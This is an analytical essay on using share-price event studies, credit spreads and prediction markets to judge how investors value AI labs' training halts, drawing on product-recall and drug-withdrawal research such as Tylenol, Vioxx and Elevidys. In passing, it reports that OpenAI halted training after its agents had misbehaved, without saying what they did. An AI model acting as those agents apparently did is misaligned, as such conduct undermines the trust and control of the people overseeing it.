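A price change also doesn't show that investors have judged the company correctly. When the US Supreme Court heard a securities fraud case against Halliburton, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether event studies could distinguish the effect of the facts from an irrational reaction to them. A lawyer replied that they were very effective at this, but *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* explains that event studies can identify a highly unusual price change, not whether it was rational. *Event Studies*, an online textbook chapter, cites a study of company acquisitions by Ben-David and colleagues (2026), which found that the buyer's abnormal return on announcement was uncorrelated with later measures of the value the deal created. The return mostly reflected news about the buyer's existing business. Investors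 may likewise treat a halt mainly as news about the lab's finances or progress, and hardly think about safety.

### News that investors expect or hear early

A share price responds only to the part of the news that investors had not expected. Suppose a halt would reduce a lab's market value by $20 billion and investors already think it 60% likely. The share price will already reflect $12 billion of the loss, so the announcement will lower the lab's value by only another $8 billion. If investors had expected a six-month pause, they might welcome a six-week one. If a lab halts models regularly, its announcements should therefore move the price less over time, whether or not investors believe the lab. MacKinlay noted that event studies have worked poorly for new regulations because politicians debate them in public long before adopting them, which gives investors time to anticipate them.

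Leaks cause a similar problem. In MacKinlay's sample, companies that later reported disappointing earnings had a CAR of −0.86% over the 20 trading days before the announcement, compared with an abnormal return of −0.68% on the day. A lab's staff, cloud suppliers and business partners may know about a halt weeks before the public does, particularly if the lab discloses it late. The analyst can start the window earlier to catch any leak, but this makes the estimate much less precise. In the invented example, a 21-day window would raise the standard error from $17 billion to $46 billion.

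### Other news and badly timed events

A confounding event is other news in the same window that could have moved the price. AI labs often create this problem by announcing several things at once. Anthropic's pretraining delay, for example, coincided with its staff moves and with OpenAI's statement on AI limits. If two pieces of news come out hours apart, the analyst can look at trades between them, but this is impossible when both are in the same essay. Unrelated news tends to average out across many companies and dates, but Brav and Heaton stressed in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* that it does not in a study of one company.

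Companies also choose when to act. Kothari and Warner pointed out that managers use private information to make such decisions, so investors may react to what the timing suggests as well as to the decision. A lab may also be more likely to halt a model when bad news is already pushing down AI shares. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, simulated a version of this problem. They gave some companies a true gain of 3% on the event day and made the event more likely on days when share prices were strongly affected by a second factor that the market model left out. The model overstated the gain by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

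Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu also reanalysed a real case. On 21 November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would be the next US Treasury Secretary. Over 11 trading days, financial companies with links to Geithner appeared to gain about 2% to 3% more than those without. But the stock market rose by more than 6% on each of the first two days, and the connected companies had an average b of 1.43, against 0.83 for the others, so they would have gained more anyway. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu then used synthetic control, which builds a comparison portfolio from shares that together moved like the affected ones before the event. When they drew the portfolio from all listed companies, the apparent gain almost disappeared.

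Comparing an AI lab's share price with those of other technology companies, as well as the whole market, improves the estimate but can remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. If one lab's halt makes investors worry about all AI companies, the comparison group will fall too, and the lab's loss will look smaller than it was.

### Too few events, too close together

MacKinlay calculated how often an event study would detect a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the true abnormal return is 2% and the standard deviation is also 2%, a study of one company will detect the effect only 17% of the time, compared with 99% for a study of 20 companies. With a standard deviation of 4%, the chance for one company falls to 8%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. Finding no significant reaction to a single halt is therefore very weak evidence that investors did not care.

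Significant results from a single company are also misleading, because they tend to exaggerate the effect. In the invented example, a one-day abnormal return must exceed 4.9% in either direction to count as significant. If a halt reduced the lab's value by 2%, a study could detect the loss only if chance made it look more than twice as large. *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation* (Dove, Heath and Heaton, 2019) develops corrections for this bias, which otherwise leads courts to overestimate the harm that a disclosure did.

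Combining several halts helps less if they happened close together, because the same news about AI affects all of them. If the abnormal returns from six halts have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, their average is only as precise as an average of 2.4 independent events. MacKinlay suggested grouping the affected shares into one portfolio and measuring how much that portfolio normally moves, which accounts for the correlation. This gives a more accurate standard error, though usually a larger one.

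### New and private companies

A newly listed company has almost no price history from which to estimate a and b. Anthropic had completed only about six trading sessions when it announced its November delay. When the market's move is one standard deviation from its average, uncertainty about a and b adds less than 2% to the variance of an abnormal return under MacKinlay's formula with 120 days of data, but a third with six days. The analyst also has to estimate the share's normal volatility from those few days, when trading may be unusually turbulent as the first investors settle on a price.

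One solution is the market-adjusted model, which needs no earlier data because it sets a to 0 and b to 1. MacKinlay recommended it only when necessary, since these values may be wrong. If the true b is 2 and the market falls by 2%, an analyst using the model will wrongly attribute a 2% loss to the announcement, or $8 billion for a company worth $400 billion. The analyst could instead estimate b from similar companies that have traded for longer, but a frontier lab may have few close equivalents.

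A private lab has no daily share price. Its funding rounds put a value on it, but they may be months apart, and investors often negotiate special rights that make the headline price hard to interpret. Analysts can look instead at listed companies that own part of the lab or do business with it, but news about the lab has only a faint effect on their share prices. Suppose a $3 trillion company owns a quarter of an $800 billion lab. If a halt reduces the lab's value by 5%, the owner loses $10 billion, or 0.3% of its own value, which is less than many large companies' shares move on an ordinary day.

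These companies may also have mixed interests. Google has invested in Anthropic and competes with it, so a delay at Anthropic could reduce the value of Google's stake while making Google's own models more valuable. A chipmaker might lose orders if a lab trains less, or gain them if the lab moves its work to more secure computers.

### Sales, bonds and prediction markets

Sales can help to separate the effect of reputation from the other causes of a price change. The 2026 training pauses left existing products on sale, so if businesses stopped renewing their contracts soon afterwards, they may have lost trust in the lab. Comparing the lab's renewals with those of its rivals would control for changes that affected the whole industry. However, sales figures arrive slowly, and other events can affect them. For example, OpenAI closed ChatGPT Pro to new customers in September, so a drop in new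 subscribers that month would be weak evidence of how customers viewed its safety pause.

Credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand to hold a company's bonds instead of safer government ones, can help isolate the risk of disaster. Bondholders receive fixed payments, so they gain little if a new model is a great success but can lose heavily if an accident bankrupts the lab. If a lab's share price fell after a halt while its credit spread narrowed, investors probably thought the halt had reduced the lab's profits but made it safer. The two movements together would be better evidence of what investors believed than either alone. MacKinlay noted that event studies need little modification for debt, though many bonds trade too rarely to give a reliable daily price. A very financially secure company's spread may also barely change.

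Prediction markets come closer to measuring belief in a specific claim. Traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if a stated event happens, so the price is roughly the probability they assign to it. Suppose a contract that pays if a lab releases its next model by March falls from 70 cents to 40 cents after the lab announces a delay. Traders evidently think the delay is real, though they may still doubt that safety was the reason. A contract on the lab's motives would be hard to settle because nobody could verify them. A more useful contract might pay out if the lab restarted training before an outside evaluator had approved its safeguards. Its price would show whether traders expected the lab to keep its word, if enough people traded it and the public could find out when training restarted.

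## Do investors reward companies that recall products before they are forced to?

Companies recall products far more often than AI labs halt models, and economists have measured how recalls affect share prices since the 1980s. In a proactive recall, a company acts before reported injuries or regulatory pressure force it to. In a passive recall, it waits, often until customers have complained or someone has died. The best-known study comparing the two found that proactive recalls cost shareholders more, the opposite of what we would expect if investors valued caution for its own sake. Some other evidence suggests that proactive recalls cost shareholders less.

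### What a recall costs shareholders

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, compared shareholders' losses with the direct cost of a recall, such as repairing cars or destroying contaminated medicine. A 1984 conference version of the paper gives figures for 32 recalls of drugs and other medical products. The makers' shares lost an average of 6.1% relative to the market over ten trading days, and fell in nine cases out of ten. The direct costs averaged 0.5% of a company's market value, about a twelfth as much.

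The losses on car recalls were smaller but also seemed out of proportion to the direct cost of the recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman studied 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler and found an average loss of 1.6% over 11 trading days. Shareholders lost about $200 per recalled car, in 1981 prices. General Motors spent about $35 per car on recalls in 1982.

Jarrell and Peltzman attributed most of the difference to lost goodwill, meaning that investors expected customers to buy less of everything the company made. They said they could not explain why the loss was so large. Lawsuits did not seem to be enough to account for it. In the one case where they could estimate the legal bills, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, all the known and projected costs came to less than a third of the fall in market value. They also found no link between the number of cars in a recall and the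 percentage loss, perhaps because the cost of a repair varied from about $10 to $1,000.

Gerard Butters of the US Federal Trade Commission, commenting on the paper at the conference, suspected that investors were overreacting. If a share that has fallen too far recovers only over months or years, other investors have little chance to profit from the mistake, so it can persist. Investors may have overreacted in a similar way when Firestone recalled tyres fitted to the Ford Explorer. According to *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004), they at first reacted as if the companies would suffer every potential loss, then corrected the price as the actual costs became known.

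The result for cars has not held up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the recalls from 1975 to 1981, the years in which Jarrell and Peltzman had found the largest losses. They corrected the classification of some recalls and dropped any that overlapped with another, which left 29 of the original 63. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, reports that the average loss fell from 2.5% to a statistically insignificant 0.3%, and that only one of the 29 recalls significantly affected the company's shares.

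Dropping more than half of the recalls also made the estimate less precise. If the remaining 29 were as variable as the original 63, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 2.0% to a gain of about 1.4%. The re-examination is therefore good evidence against a typical loss of 2.5%, but not against a loss of 1% or 1.5%. *Product Reliability and Firm Value* (Barber and Darrough, 1996), a later study of American and Japanese carmakers, again found significant losses.

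Stephan's own study, an undergraduate thesis, covers 201 recalls of at least 250,000 cars each. The average abnormal return was slightly positive, with a confidence interval from about -0.4% to about +1.0%. That range excludes the average loss that Jarrell and Peltzman found. But some recalls seem to have affected share prices. In a five-day window, 26 of the 201 had a statistically significant effect, when chance alone would produce about ten.

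| Study | Recalls | Period | Trading days around the news | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 32, drugs and other medical products | 1974–82 | 4 before to 5 after | −6.1% |
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116, cars | 1967–81 | 5 before to 5 after | −1.6% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29, cars | 1975–81 | 5 before to 5 after | −0.3%, not significant |
| Stephan | 201, cars | 1980–2016 | 5 before to 5 after | +0.3%, not significant |

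Stephan suggests that car recalls have become so common that investors now allow for them in advance. Jarrell and Peltzman had already noticed this problem in their sample, where each carmaker had two or three major recalls a year, or roughly one in every ten two-week periods. They therefore estimated that the true cost of a recall was nearer 1.8% than 1.6%. Drug recalls were much rarer for any one company, which may partly explain why they did more damage.

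Investors may also expect more faults in some products than in others. *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* (Thirumalai and Sinha, 2011) found no significant average loss from recalls of medical devices, possibly because investors know new technology tends to go wrong and have already lowered their expectations. If so, a faulty model might not greatly shock investors in AI labs either.

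The kind of fault matters too. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Food Safety Recalls on Stock Prices*, Qi and Bovay studied American meat and poultry recalls in the most serious official category between 2014 and 2024. The average loss was 1.5%. Recalls for contamination cost shareholders 4.0% by the thirtieth day, while small recalls and those for incorrect labels had no significant effect. The remedy can also matter. In *The Effect of Product Recall Announcements on Shareholder Wealth*, Davidson and Worrell (1992) found that, for products other than cars, losses were larger when the company replaced the product or refunded the price than when it inspected and repaired it.

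### The penalty for acting early

In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that proactive recalls led to worse abnormal returns than passive ones, whatever the characteristics of the company or product. They studied consumer product recalls overseen by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission from 1996 to 2007.

Their explanation is that investors cannot see how bad a defect is, so they judge it by how the company behaves. Recalls are expensive and embarrassing, so when a company issues one before anyone has forced it to, investors conclude that the defect must be serious enough to leave it no choice.

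To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20% of defects are severe and will cost a company 6% of its value, while the rest are mild and will cost 1%. Companies recall early for 60% of the severe defects but only 15% of the mild ones. Half of early recalls then involve a severe defect, compared with about a tenth of late ones. Investors who know this will mark a company down by 3.5% after an early recall and by about 1.5% after a late one.

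In this example investors are right to worry more about an early recall, because companies act sooner when the defect is worse. Statisticians call this selection, and it makes the comparison between early and later recalls a misleading guide to what a company should do. Suppose acting early reduces the loss by one percentage point for every defect, because fewer people are hurt and fewer sue. Early recalls would still show a larger average loss, 2.5% against 1.5% for later ones, even though every company would do better by acting early. Researchers can adjust for the severity they observe, but a company usually knows more about its defect than they do.

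Car recalls provide direct evidence of selection, although the pattern is not as simple as in the example. In *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, Rupp and Taylor (2002) compared recalls initiated by the US government with those initiated by carmakers, using data on the six largest manufacturers from 1980 to 1998. The government's recalls were larger but less hazardous, and tended to involve older models and financially weak companies. Carmakers were more likely to initiate inexpensive recalls. So a company that recalls its own cars tends to have a more dangerous fault, as Chen, Ganesan and Liu's explanation requires, but also a less expensive recall.

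Those differences may cancel out in the share price. Rupp (2001), in *Are government initiated recalls more damaging for shareholders?*, examined car recalls from 1973 to 1998 and found that investors' reaction did not depend on who initiated them. But this doesn't quite test whether investors reward proactive recalls, because a carmaker may initiate a recall only after dozens of deaths.

The difference could also come from how event studies measure losses. By the time a company announces a passive recall, investors have often read about injuries, complaints or an official investigation, and the share price has already fallen. Suppose an early recall costs a company 5% of its value and takes investors by surprise. Another company with the same defect waits, which raises the eventual cost to 8% because more customers are hurt. If investors already think that company's recall is 75% likely,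 its shares will have lost 6% before the announcement and will lose only another 2% on it. An event study of the two announcements would show a 5% loss for the company that acted early and a 2% loss for the company that waited, although waiting cost more.

Researchers can reduce this bias by measuring returns from an earlier date. For drugs, Jarrell and Peltzman usually started from the first press report of a problem instead of the recall. Johnson & Johnson's 15.9% loss in the 1982 Tylenol case therefore includes the reaction to news of the poisonings, and does not show what investors thought of its decision to recall 22 million packages. Rupp (2004), in *The Attributes of a Costly Recall*, adjusted the abnormal returns for how surprising each car recall was. This adjustment is especially important when comparing early recalls with late ones, because early recalls nearly always surprise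 investors more.

Other studies have not confirmed that investors punish proactive recalls. Zhao and colleagues (2013) found in *The Financial Impact of Product Recall Announcements in China* that investors reacted more negatively to passive recalls, and suggested that Chinese investors saw proactive companies as more responsible. The evidence was limited, however, as an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction*, covered only 29 recalls.

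*Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018) used a larger sample of 296 announcements from several industries and countries over ten years. Recalls reduced share prices overall, and the size of the loss varied with the industry and the hazard. The study did not confirm a difference between proactive and passive companies, although share prices rose after some proactive recalls. These studies give a company little reason to expect a reward for acting early, but they don't show that acting early causes the loss.

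Managers may hesitate to recall a product voluntarily even if the recall wouldn't hurt shareholders. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in a review of research on recalls, note that managers may suppress voluntary recalls because they worry about looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects. A manager who waits for the regulator to order a recall can at least say that the decision wasn't theirs.

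### Whether early recalls pay off later

A window of a few days captures only what investors expect at the time. If a proactive recall makes customers more loyal, or prevents lawsuits that investors had not foreseen, the benefit will appear later. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, looked for such benefits after 280 car recalls between 2005 and 2015.

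They measured both the immediate reaction and the long-term return, using calendar-time portfolios. In this method, the researcher imagines buying shares in every company that has had a recall within a set period, such as the past year, updates the list each month, and compares the portfolio's monthly returns with those of similar shares. Grouping the shares also accounts for overlap between recalls.

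Companies that recalled products voluntarily, tried to put things right afterwards and showed commitment to their brands did best in the long term, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*. This is compatible with Chen, Ganesan and Liu's finding, because investors might sell when they learn of a serious defect, then find over the following year that the company has handled it better than they feared.

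The long-term result is also harder to interpret. Many things besides a recall affect a carmaker over a year, and a well-run company may both recall cars promptly and do well for unrelated reasons. Share prices also drift much further over a year than over a few days. Averaging over many recalls helps, but the industry has only a few large companies, so the same ones appear repeatedly. The study is better evidence that early recalls do no lasting harm than that they make a company more valuable.

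### The penalty for going first

A company that decides to act before regulators do must also decide whether to act before its competitors. Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Hiding in the Herd*, analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% of them came in clusters. A typical cluster began when one carmaker announced a recall after 16 days without any. An average of 7.6 more recalls followed, and the cluster lasted about 34 days.

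To identify the clusters, they used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Similar models are used to study earthquakes and aftershocks. They then used the model to classify each recall as leading or following, and carried out an event study of each group.

Investors penalised leading recalls by up to 67% more than following ones. If a company that followed lost 0.6% of its value, for example, a company that led could lose as much as 1.0%. The advantage of following shrank as more time passed after the leading recall. The penalty for leading was larger the longer carmakers had gone without a recall, which gave each of them more reason to wait for another to go first.

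Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, reports that Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves in August 2017, and within days Honda announced a fuel tank recall and Chrysler one for an oil hose. The researchers think that carmakers, consciously or not, hold back their recalls until a competitor has gone first. They say this may explain the long delays before Toyota's recall for unintended acceleration, which was associated with 37 deaths, and General Motors' recall for faulty ignition switches, which were associated with 124.

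Carmakers' recalls might also cluster for more innocent reasons. Many carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers, so one faulty component can lead to several recalls, as happened with Takata's airbags. A competitor's recall may also prompt engineers to check their own cars. The followers' losses may look smaller than they are, because investors may have marked down their shares when the leader announced its recall, before the followers' own event windows began. The clusters alone cannot show how long each company had known about its defect.

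Better records could show which companies delayed their recalls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the date a company became aware of a defect as well as the date it began the recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees car recalls, did not require an awareness date when the study came out. The researchers proposed that it require one, so that the public could see such delays.

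### When the product was never on sale

A company that withholds a product has no repairs or refunds to pay for, so the differences that Davidson and Worrell found between remedies don't apply. Nobody can sue over injuries from a product they never had, either. But avoiding these costs may not protect shareholders much. In Jarrell and Peltzman's data, direct costs accounted for a small part of the loss, and investors seemed to react mostly to what the recall implied about the rest of the business. Investors could draw similar conclusions from a model that a lab is afraid to release.

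Shareholders also lose the income that the product would have earned. Research on product launches gives a rough idea of how much. Eslami, Eshghi and Sadeh (2025), in *New Product Development Announcements and Shareholder Value*, combined 59 studies of 56,262 new-product announcements and found an average abnormal return of 1.2%. At that rate, a lab worth $400 billion might lose about $4.8 billion by cancelling a typical new product, and far less by delaying it six weeks. A cancelled model could matter considerably more than this, because a frontier lab depends on a few models, whereas most companies in such studies sell many products. Investors will also have expected some of the launches before they were announced, so the average understates what those products were worth.

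Chen, Ganesan and Liu's explanation probably applies more strongly to AI labs than to makers of consumer goods. A recall notice normally describes the defect, the products affected and what customers should do, and the FDA grades the hazard of each drug recall. A lab that halts a model does not have to disclose any of this, so outsiders have to infer more from the decision. They may not infer something bad, though, since a model, unlike a typical consumer product, can be dangerous because it is unusually capable, as Claude Mythos Preview was.

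OpenAI's halt in September 2026 roughly resembles a passive recall, because the company stopped training after its agents had misbehaved. Anthropic's delay that November is closer to a proactive recall, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. The recall studies suggest that investors would find Anthropic's decision more surprising and might wonder what the company had discovered. They also suggest caution in comparing the two companies, since investors may react calmly to a halt that follows an incident because the incident has already lowered their opinion of the lab, not because they approve of the halt.

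Labs may have the same reason as carmakers to avoid going first, since a lab that halts a model after a long quiet period will attract more attention than one that does so a week after a rival. The public learned of Anthropic's summer pause two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own. Two disclosures are far too few to show that either lab timed its disclosure to attract less attention, and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares to protect at the time. It would be much easier to tell if labs had to record when they first noticed a problem, when they stopped work and when they told the public.

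## What happened to companies that withdrew drugs?

A company that withdraws a drug usually stops selling it for good, so its shareholders lose all the income they expected from it. A carmaker, by contrast, usually repairs the cars it recalls and keeps selling the model. Drug withdrawals are also rare enough to surprise investors. Cawley and Rizzo (2005), in *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals*, put the number at about 75 in the United States between 1969 and 2002, or 1% of all marketed drugs.

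### What shareholders lose

In *Wealth Effect of Drug Withdrawals on Firms and Their Competitors*, Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002) examined withdrawals between 1966 and 1998. Shareholders suffered significant losses both when reports of adverse reactions appeared and when the company withdrew the drug, so an event study of the withdrawal alone would miss some of the losses. Competitors' shares rose significantly in the five days after a withdrawal.

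Smaller companies suffered worse losses, as one would expect if a single drug made up more of their business. Losses were milder when several companies withdrew the same type of drug, perhaps because investors blamed the drug rather than the company. They were also milder when patients could switch to a substitute, which may just be because competition had already kept the drug's profits low.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies lost more when they withdrew a drug late in clinical trials than when they withdrew one already on sale. A drug in trials has earned nothing yet, but it can make up much of a company's value because most of its patent life lies ahead. In 2000, Bristol Myers Squibb withdrew its application to sell Vanlev, a blood pressure drug, because of a potentially life-threatening side effect. Its shares fell 23%, a loss of $30 billion (Zhang, 2006, *The Financial and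 Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*). An AI lab that cancels an unreleased model could lose value in the same way, but it can often train a replacement within months, whereas a new drug takes about 15 years to reach patients.

Some of the loss has little to do with the drug itself. *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events* (Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee, 2021) examined drugs that stayed on sale but had to carry new safety warnings. The companies lost between $569 million and $882 million on average, although the affected drugs lost only $186 million in sales over the rest of their patent lives. Higgins and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to a decline in future innovation.

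A withdrawal can also hurt the products a company still sells. Zhang analysed two large withdrawals, the diabetes drug Rezulin in 2000 and the cholesterol drug Baycol in 2001. In both cases the company's share price fell, its other drugs sold less well and its marketing became less effective. Drug companies give each product its own brand name, which ought to limit the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI sell nearly all their models under the names Claude and GPT, so they have less protection.

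### Voluntary withdrawals and official requests

Nearly every drug withdrawal in the United States is formally voluntary. The FDA usually asks a company to withdraw a drug and begins the slower process of forcing a withdrawal only if the company refuses. By 2005, Cawley and Rizzo could find only one refusal, by the maker of the diabetes drug phenformin in 1976. They classified all seven withdrawals in their own study as voluntary, including those of the diet drugs Pondimin and Redux, which the FDA had requested.

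Comparing "voluntary" with "ordered" withdrawals would therefore group companies that volunteered with companies that gave in to pressure. Outsiders could make the same mistake with AI labs. A lab that stopped training after a private call from an official could truthfully describe its halt as voluntary, but the halt would be little evidence of the lab's caution.

Even studies that can separate voluntary recalls from involuntary ones have not found that investors prefer the voluntary kind, according to Chang and Chang's *Corporate Motivations of Product Recall Strategy*. Chang and Chang suggest that voluntary recalls are harder to interpret because managers have mixed motives, whereas investors know why a recall happened when a regulator ordered it.

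Kim (2023), in *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, measured how quickly companies recalled drugs rather than whether they did so voluntarily. Kim used FDA records from 2012 to 2017 to find the time between the first report of an adverse reaction and the start of the recall, then divided the recalls into five groups by speed. The fastest group's shares outperformed the slowest group's by 7.0 percentage points over the 30 days after the recall, and by 13.1 points over 60 days.

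This seems to contradict Chen, Ganesan and Liu's finding that proactive recalls of consumer products led to worse returns. The difference may come from how long the researchers tracked share prices, since Liu, Shankar and Yun's more favourable results for voluntary recalls also came from a longer period. Selection could also explain the difference, because a company can recall a mislabelled bottle within days at little cost but may need years to establish that a drug damages the heart.

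Kim also found that companies under pressure to meet short-term profit targets were 48% to 77.5% less likely to recall a drug than other companies making the same drug. Anthropic exposed itself to more of this pressure when it listed its shares, and its November delay eleven days later went against that incentive.

### Tylenol: the cost of someone else's crime

In 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area, killing seven people. Johnson & Johnson recalled the capsules nationwide and later brought them back in tamper-resistant packaging. In the popular account, the company's quick and open response saved the brand at little lasting cost. Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) said public confidence had been restored after a year and predicted that business schools would long study a decision by the company's chief executive, James Burke.

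Shareholders fared worse. Jarrell and Peltzman estimate that they lost 15.9% of the company's value, about as much as if investors had valued Tylenol at nothing. The brand had provided about 7% of Johnson & Johnson's sales and 15% to 20% of its profits the year before, according to Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982).

In *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, Mitchell (1989) found that Johnson & Johnson's loss far exceeded both its direct costs and other pain reliever makers' losses. Cawley and Rizzo report that Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992) also found that rivals' shares rose relative to Johnson & Johnson's. So investors thought Johnson & Johnson in particular had lost something valuable, not just that all pain relievers had become riskier to sell.

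Mitchell's explanation is that Johnson & Johnson's brand had lost some of its value. Customers cannot test a pill before they swallow it, so they pay extra for a brand they trust and stop doing so if they lose that trust. The company's future earnings from the brand are like a deposit that it forfeits when quality fails. Johnson & Johnson forfeited part of this deposit even though the poisoner was an outsider. An AI lab could similarly lose trust if criminals misused its model, even if it had taken reasonable precautions.

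Poisoners tampered with several pain relievers in the years after the first Tylenol case, but only the second Tylenol case, in 1986, caused significant stock-market losses. Tylenol had been the leading pain reliever before both attacks, so it had more to lose than the other brands. The 1986 losses suggest that the praise Johnson & Johnson won for its first recall did not protect it from losses in the next crisis.

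The product survived, as the popular story says, and the recall may well have been the best choice available. Without it, more people might have died and the brand might have disappeared. But investors still lost a lot, and nobody can observe how the shares would have performed without the recall.

### Vioxx: what the company had known

Merck withdrew Vioxx, a treatment for arthritis and other pain, on 30 September 2004. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug since its launch in 1999. A three-year trial had just shown that, after 18 months of treatment, patients taking it had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo. Merck's shares fell by 27% that day, cutting its market value by $26.8 billion, according to Zhang.

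Vioxx had sales of $2.5 billion in 2003, 11% of Merck's total. Merck estimated the direct costs of the withdrawal at $633 million for returned drugs, unsold stock and administration, about 2% of the fall in its market value. The rest of the fall had to reflect years of lost sales, the expected lawsuits and any harm to Merck's other products. By 10 November the shares were at about $26, down 42% from $45.07 before the withdrawal. A week later Standard & Poor's cut Merck's credit rating by three notches, from AAA to AA−.

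Merck had denied any link between Vioxx and heart disease until the day before it withdrew the drug, although the withdrawal itself looked responsible because Merck acted on the results of its own clinical trial. In the first Vioxx lawsuit to reach a verdict, in Texas in August 2005, the plaintiff's lawyer presented evidence that Merck scientists had worried about the heart risk two years before the drug's approval. Other documents indicated that Merck's top scientist knew of the risk in 2000 and that the company had trained its sales staff to dodge doctors' questions about it. The jury awarded the widow of a Vioxx user $253.4 million, a sum that reflected Merck's 2001 estimate of what it would gain by delaying a warning on the label.

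Merck's shares fell another 7.7% on the verdict, a loss of about $5 billion, or about 20 times the award. Investors had learned that a jury could blame Merck for what it had known, and thousands of similar lawsuits were waiting. They were not reacting to lost sales, because Vioxx had already been off the market for almost a year.

That reaction may have been too strong. Analysts' estimates of Merck's total legal costs had ranged from $4 billion to $38 billion. In 2007 the company agreed to settle most of the American cases for $4.85 billion, and an appeals court overturned the Texas verdict the following year. Evidence that a company knew of a danger can therefore reduce its market value by more than the company eventually pays, partly because investors cannot tell how many juries the evidence will persuade.

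### Elevidys: ten days in July 2025

Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys, was Sarepta Therapeutics' biggest source of revenue. Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it in 2025. In June, the company stopped supplying it to patients who could no longer walk while experts considered whether extra drugs to suppress the immune system would make it safer, as Sarepta (2025) explained in a letter to patients' families.

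On 16 July, Sarepta announced 500 job cuts and a stronger safety warning for Elevidys. It did not mention that a third patient, a 51-year-old man, had died in a trial of a different gene therapy that used the same modified virus to deliver genes into cells. The company had told the FDA about the death on 3 July, but the public found out only when the trade publication BioCentury reported it on 17 July. The table shows how the shares moved, using prices from Clinical Trials Arena's *Third gene therapy death sends Sarepta shares lower* (2025), RTTNews' *FDA Suspends Sarepta's Gene Therapy Trials After Deaths* (2025) and Asianet Newsable's *Sarepta Pauses Shipments Of DMD Drug Elevidys Amid FDA Label Review* (2025). The last figure comes from RTTNews' *Sarepta Shares Surge After FDA Recommends Lifting Hold On Elevidys Gene Therapy* (2025).

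| Date | News | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Investors respond to the job cuts and new warning | +19.5%, to $21.97 |
| 18 July, opening | Sarepta confirms the third death | −22.6%, to $17.00 |
| 18 July, rest of the day | Reuters reports that the FDA will ask Sarepta to stop all shipments | −17.2%, to $14.07 |
| 21 July | First trading day after Sarepta refuses and the FDA suspends related trials | −5.3% |
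| 21 July, after hours | Sarepta agrees to pause all shipments | −8.5% |
| 28 July, after hours | The FDA recommends resuming shipments for patients who can walk | About +47% |

Sarepta's shares lost 36% on 18 July, and nearly two-thirds of that loss came before anyone reported the FDA's request. The fall at the opening also reversed the previous day's gain, when investors didn't know about the death. The shares opened 7.5% below their price before the job cuts, so much of the apparent cost of the death fell on people who had bought the day before.

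Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, said the company had left out the death because it was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand". BMO Capital Markets then surveyed investors, and about 85% rated management's credibility at 2 or lower on a scale of 1 to 10, according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta's Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*. Unlike a share price, the survey measured investors' trust in management directly, but without an earlier survey for comparison, it does not show how much credibility Sarepta lost that week.

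Sarepta refused the FDA's request on the evening of 18 July. It argued that there was no new evidence of danger to patients who could still walk, and none of the three who died had been able to. Three days later it gave in. Ingram said that keeping a productive relationship with the FDA "required this temporary suspension". Investors sold the shares after both decisions, even though analysts thought Sarepta was right to comply, according to AP's *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* (2025). One analyst expected the pause to last three to six months. A company's shares can therefore fall on news of a pause even if investors think pausing is the least bad option, because they may still expect it to reduce revenue.

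Sarepta's pause in selling Elevidys lasted less than a week. The FDA had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the drug, but Fierce Pharma noted in *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* that the agency's announcement did not address the three earlier deaths. Sarepta's shares jumped because it could sell its main product again, although no one had shown that the product was safer. Patients who could not walk still had no access to it.

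Sarepta's June halt is better evidence of caution than its second one, because the company made it before the FDA asked for a wider halt. Its agreement to pause in late July mostly showed how much power the regulator had over it.

### Why some companies lost more than others

The size of the product seems to explain much of the initial loss in market value. Tylenol provided 7% of Johnson & Johnson's sales and Vioxx 11% of Merck's, and each company's percentage loss was a little over twice its product's share of sales. The companies differed greatly in how much blame they deserved, but this hardly shows in the first reactions. Two cases prove little, especially as the Tylenol figure covers about two weeks and adjusts for the market, while the Vioxx figure is a one-day fall. But the pattern is plausible, because investors can estimate lost sales at once and have to wait for evidence about fault.

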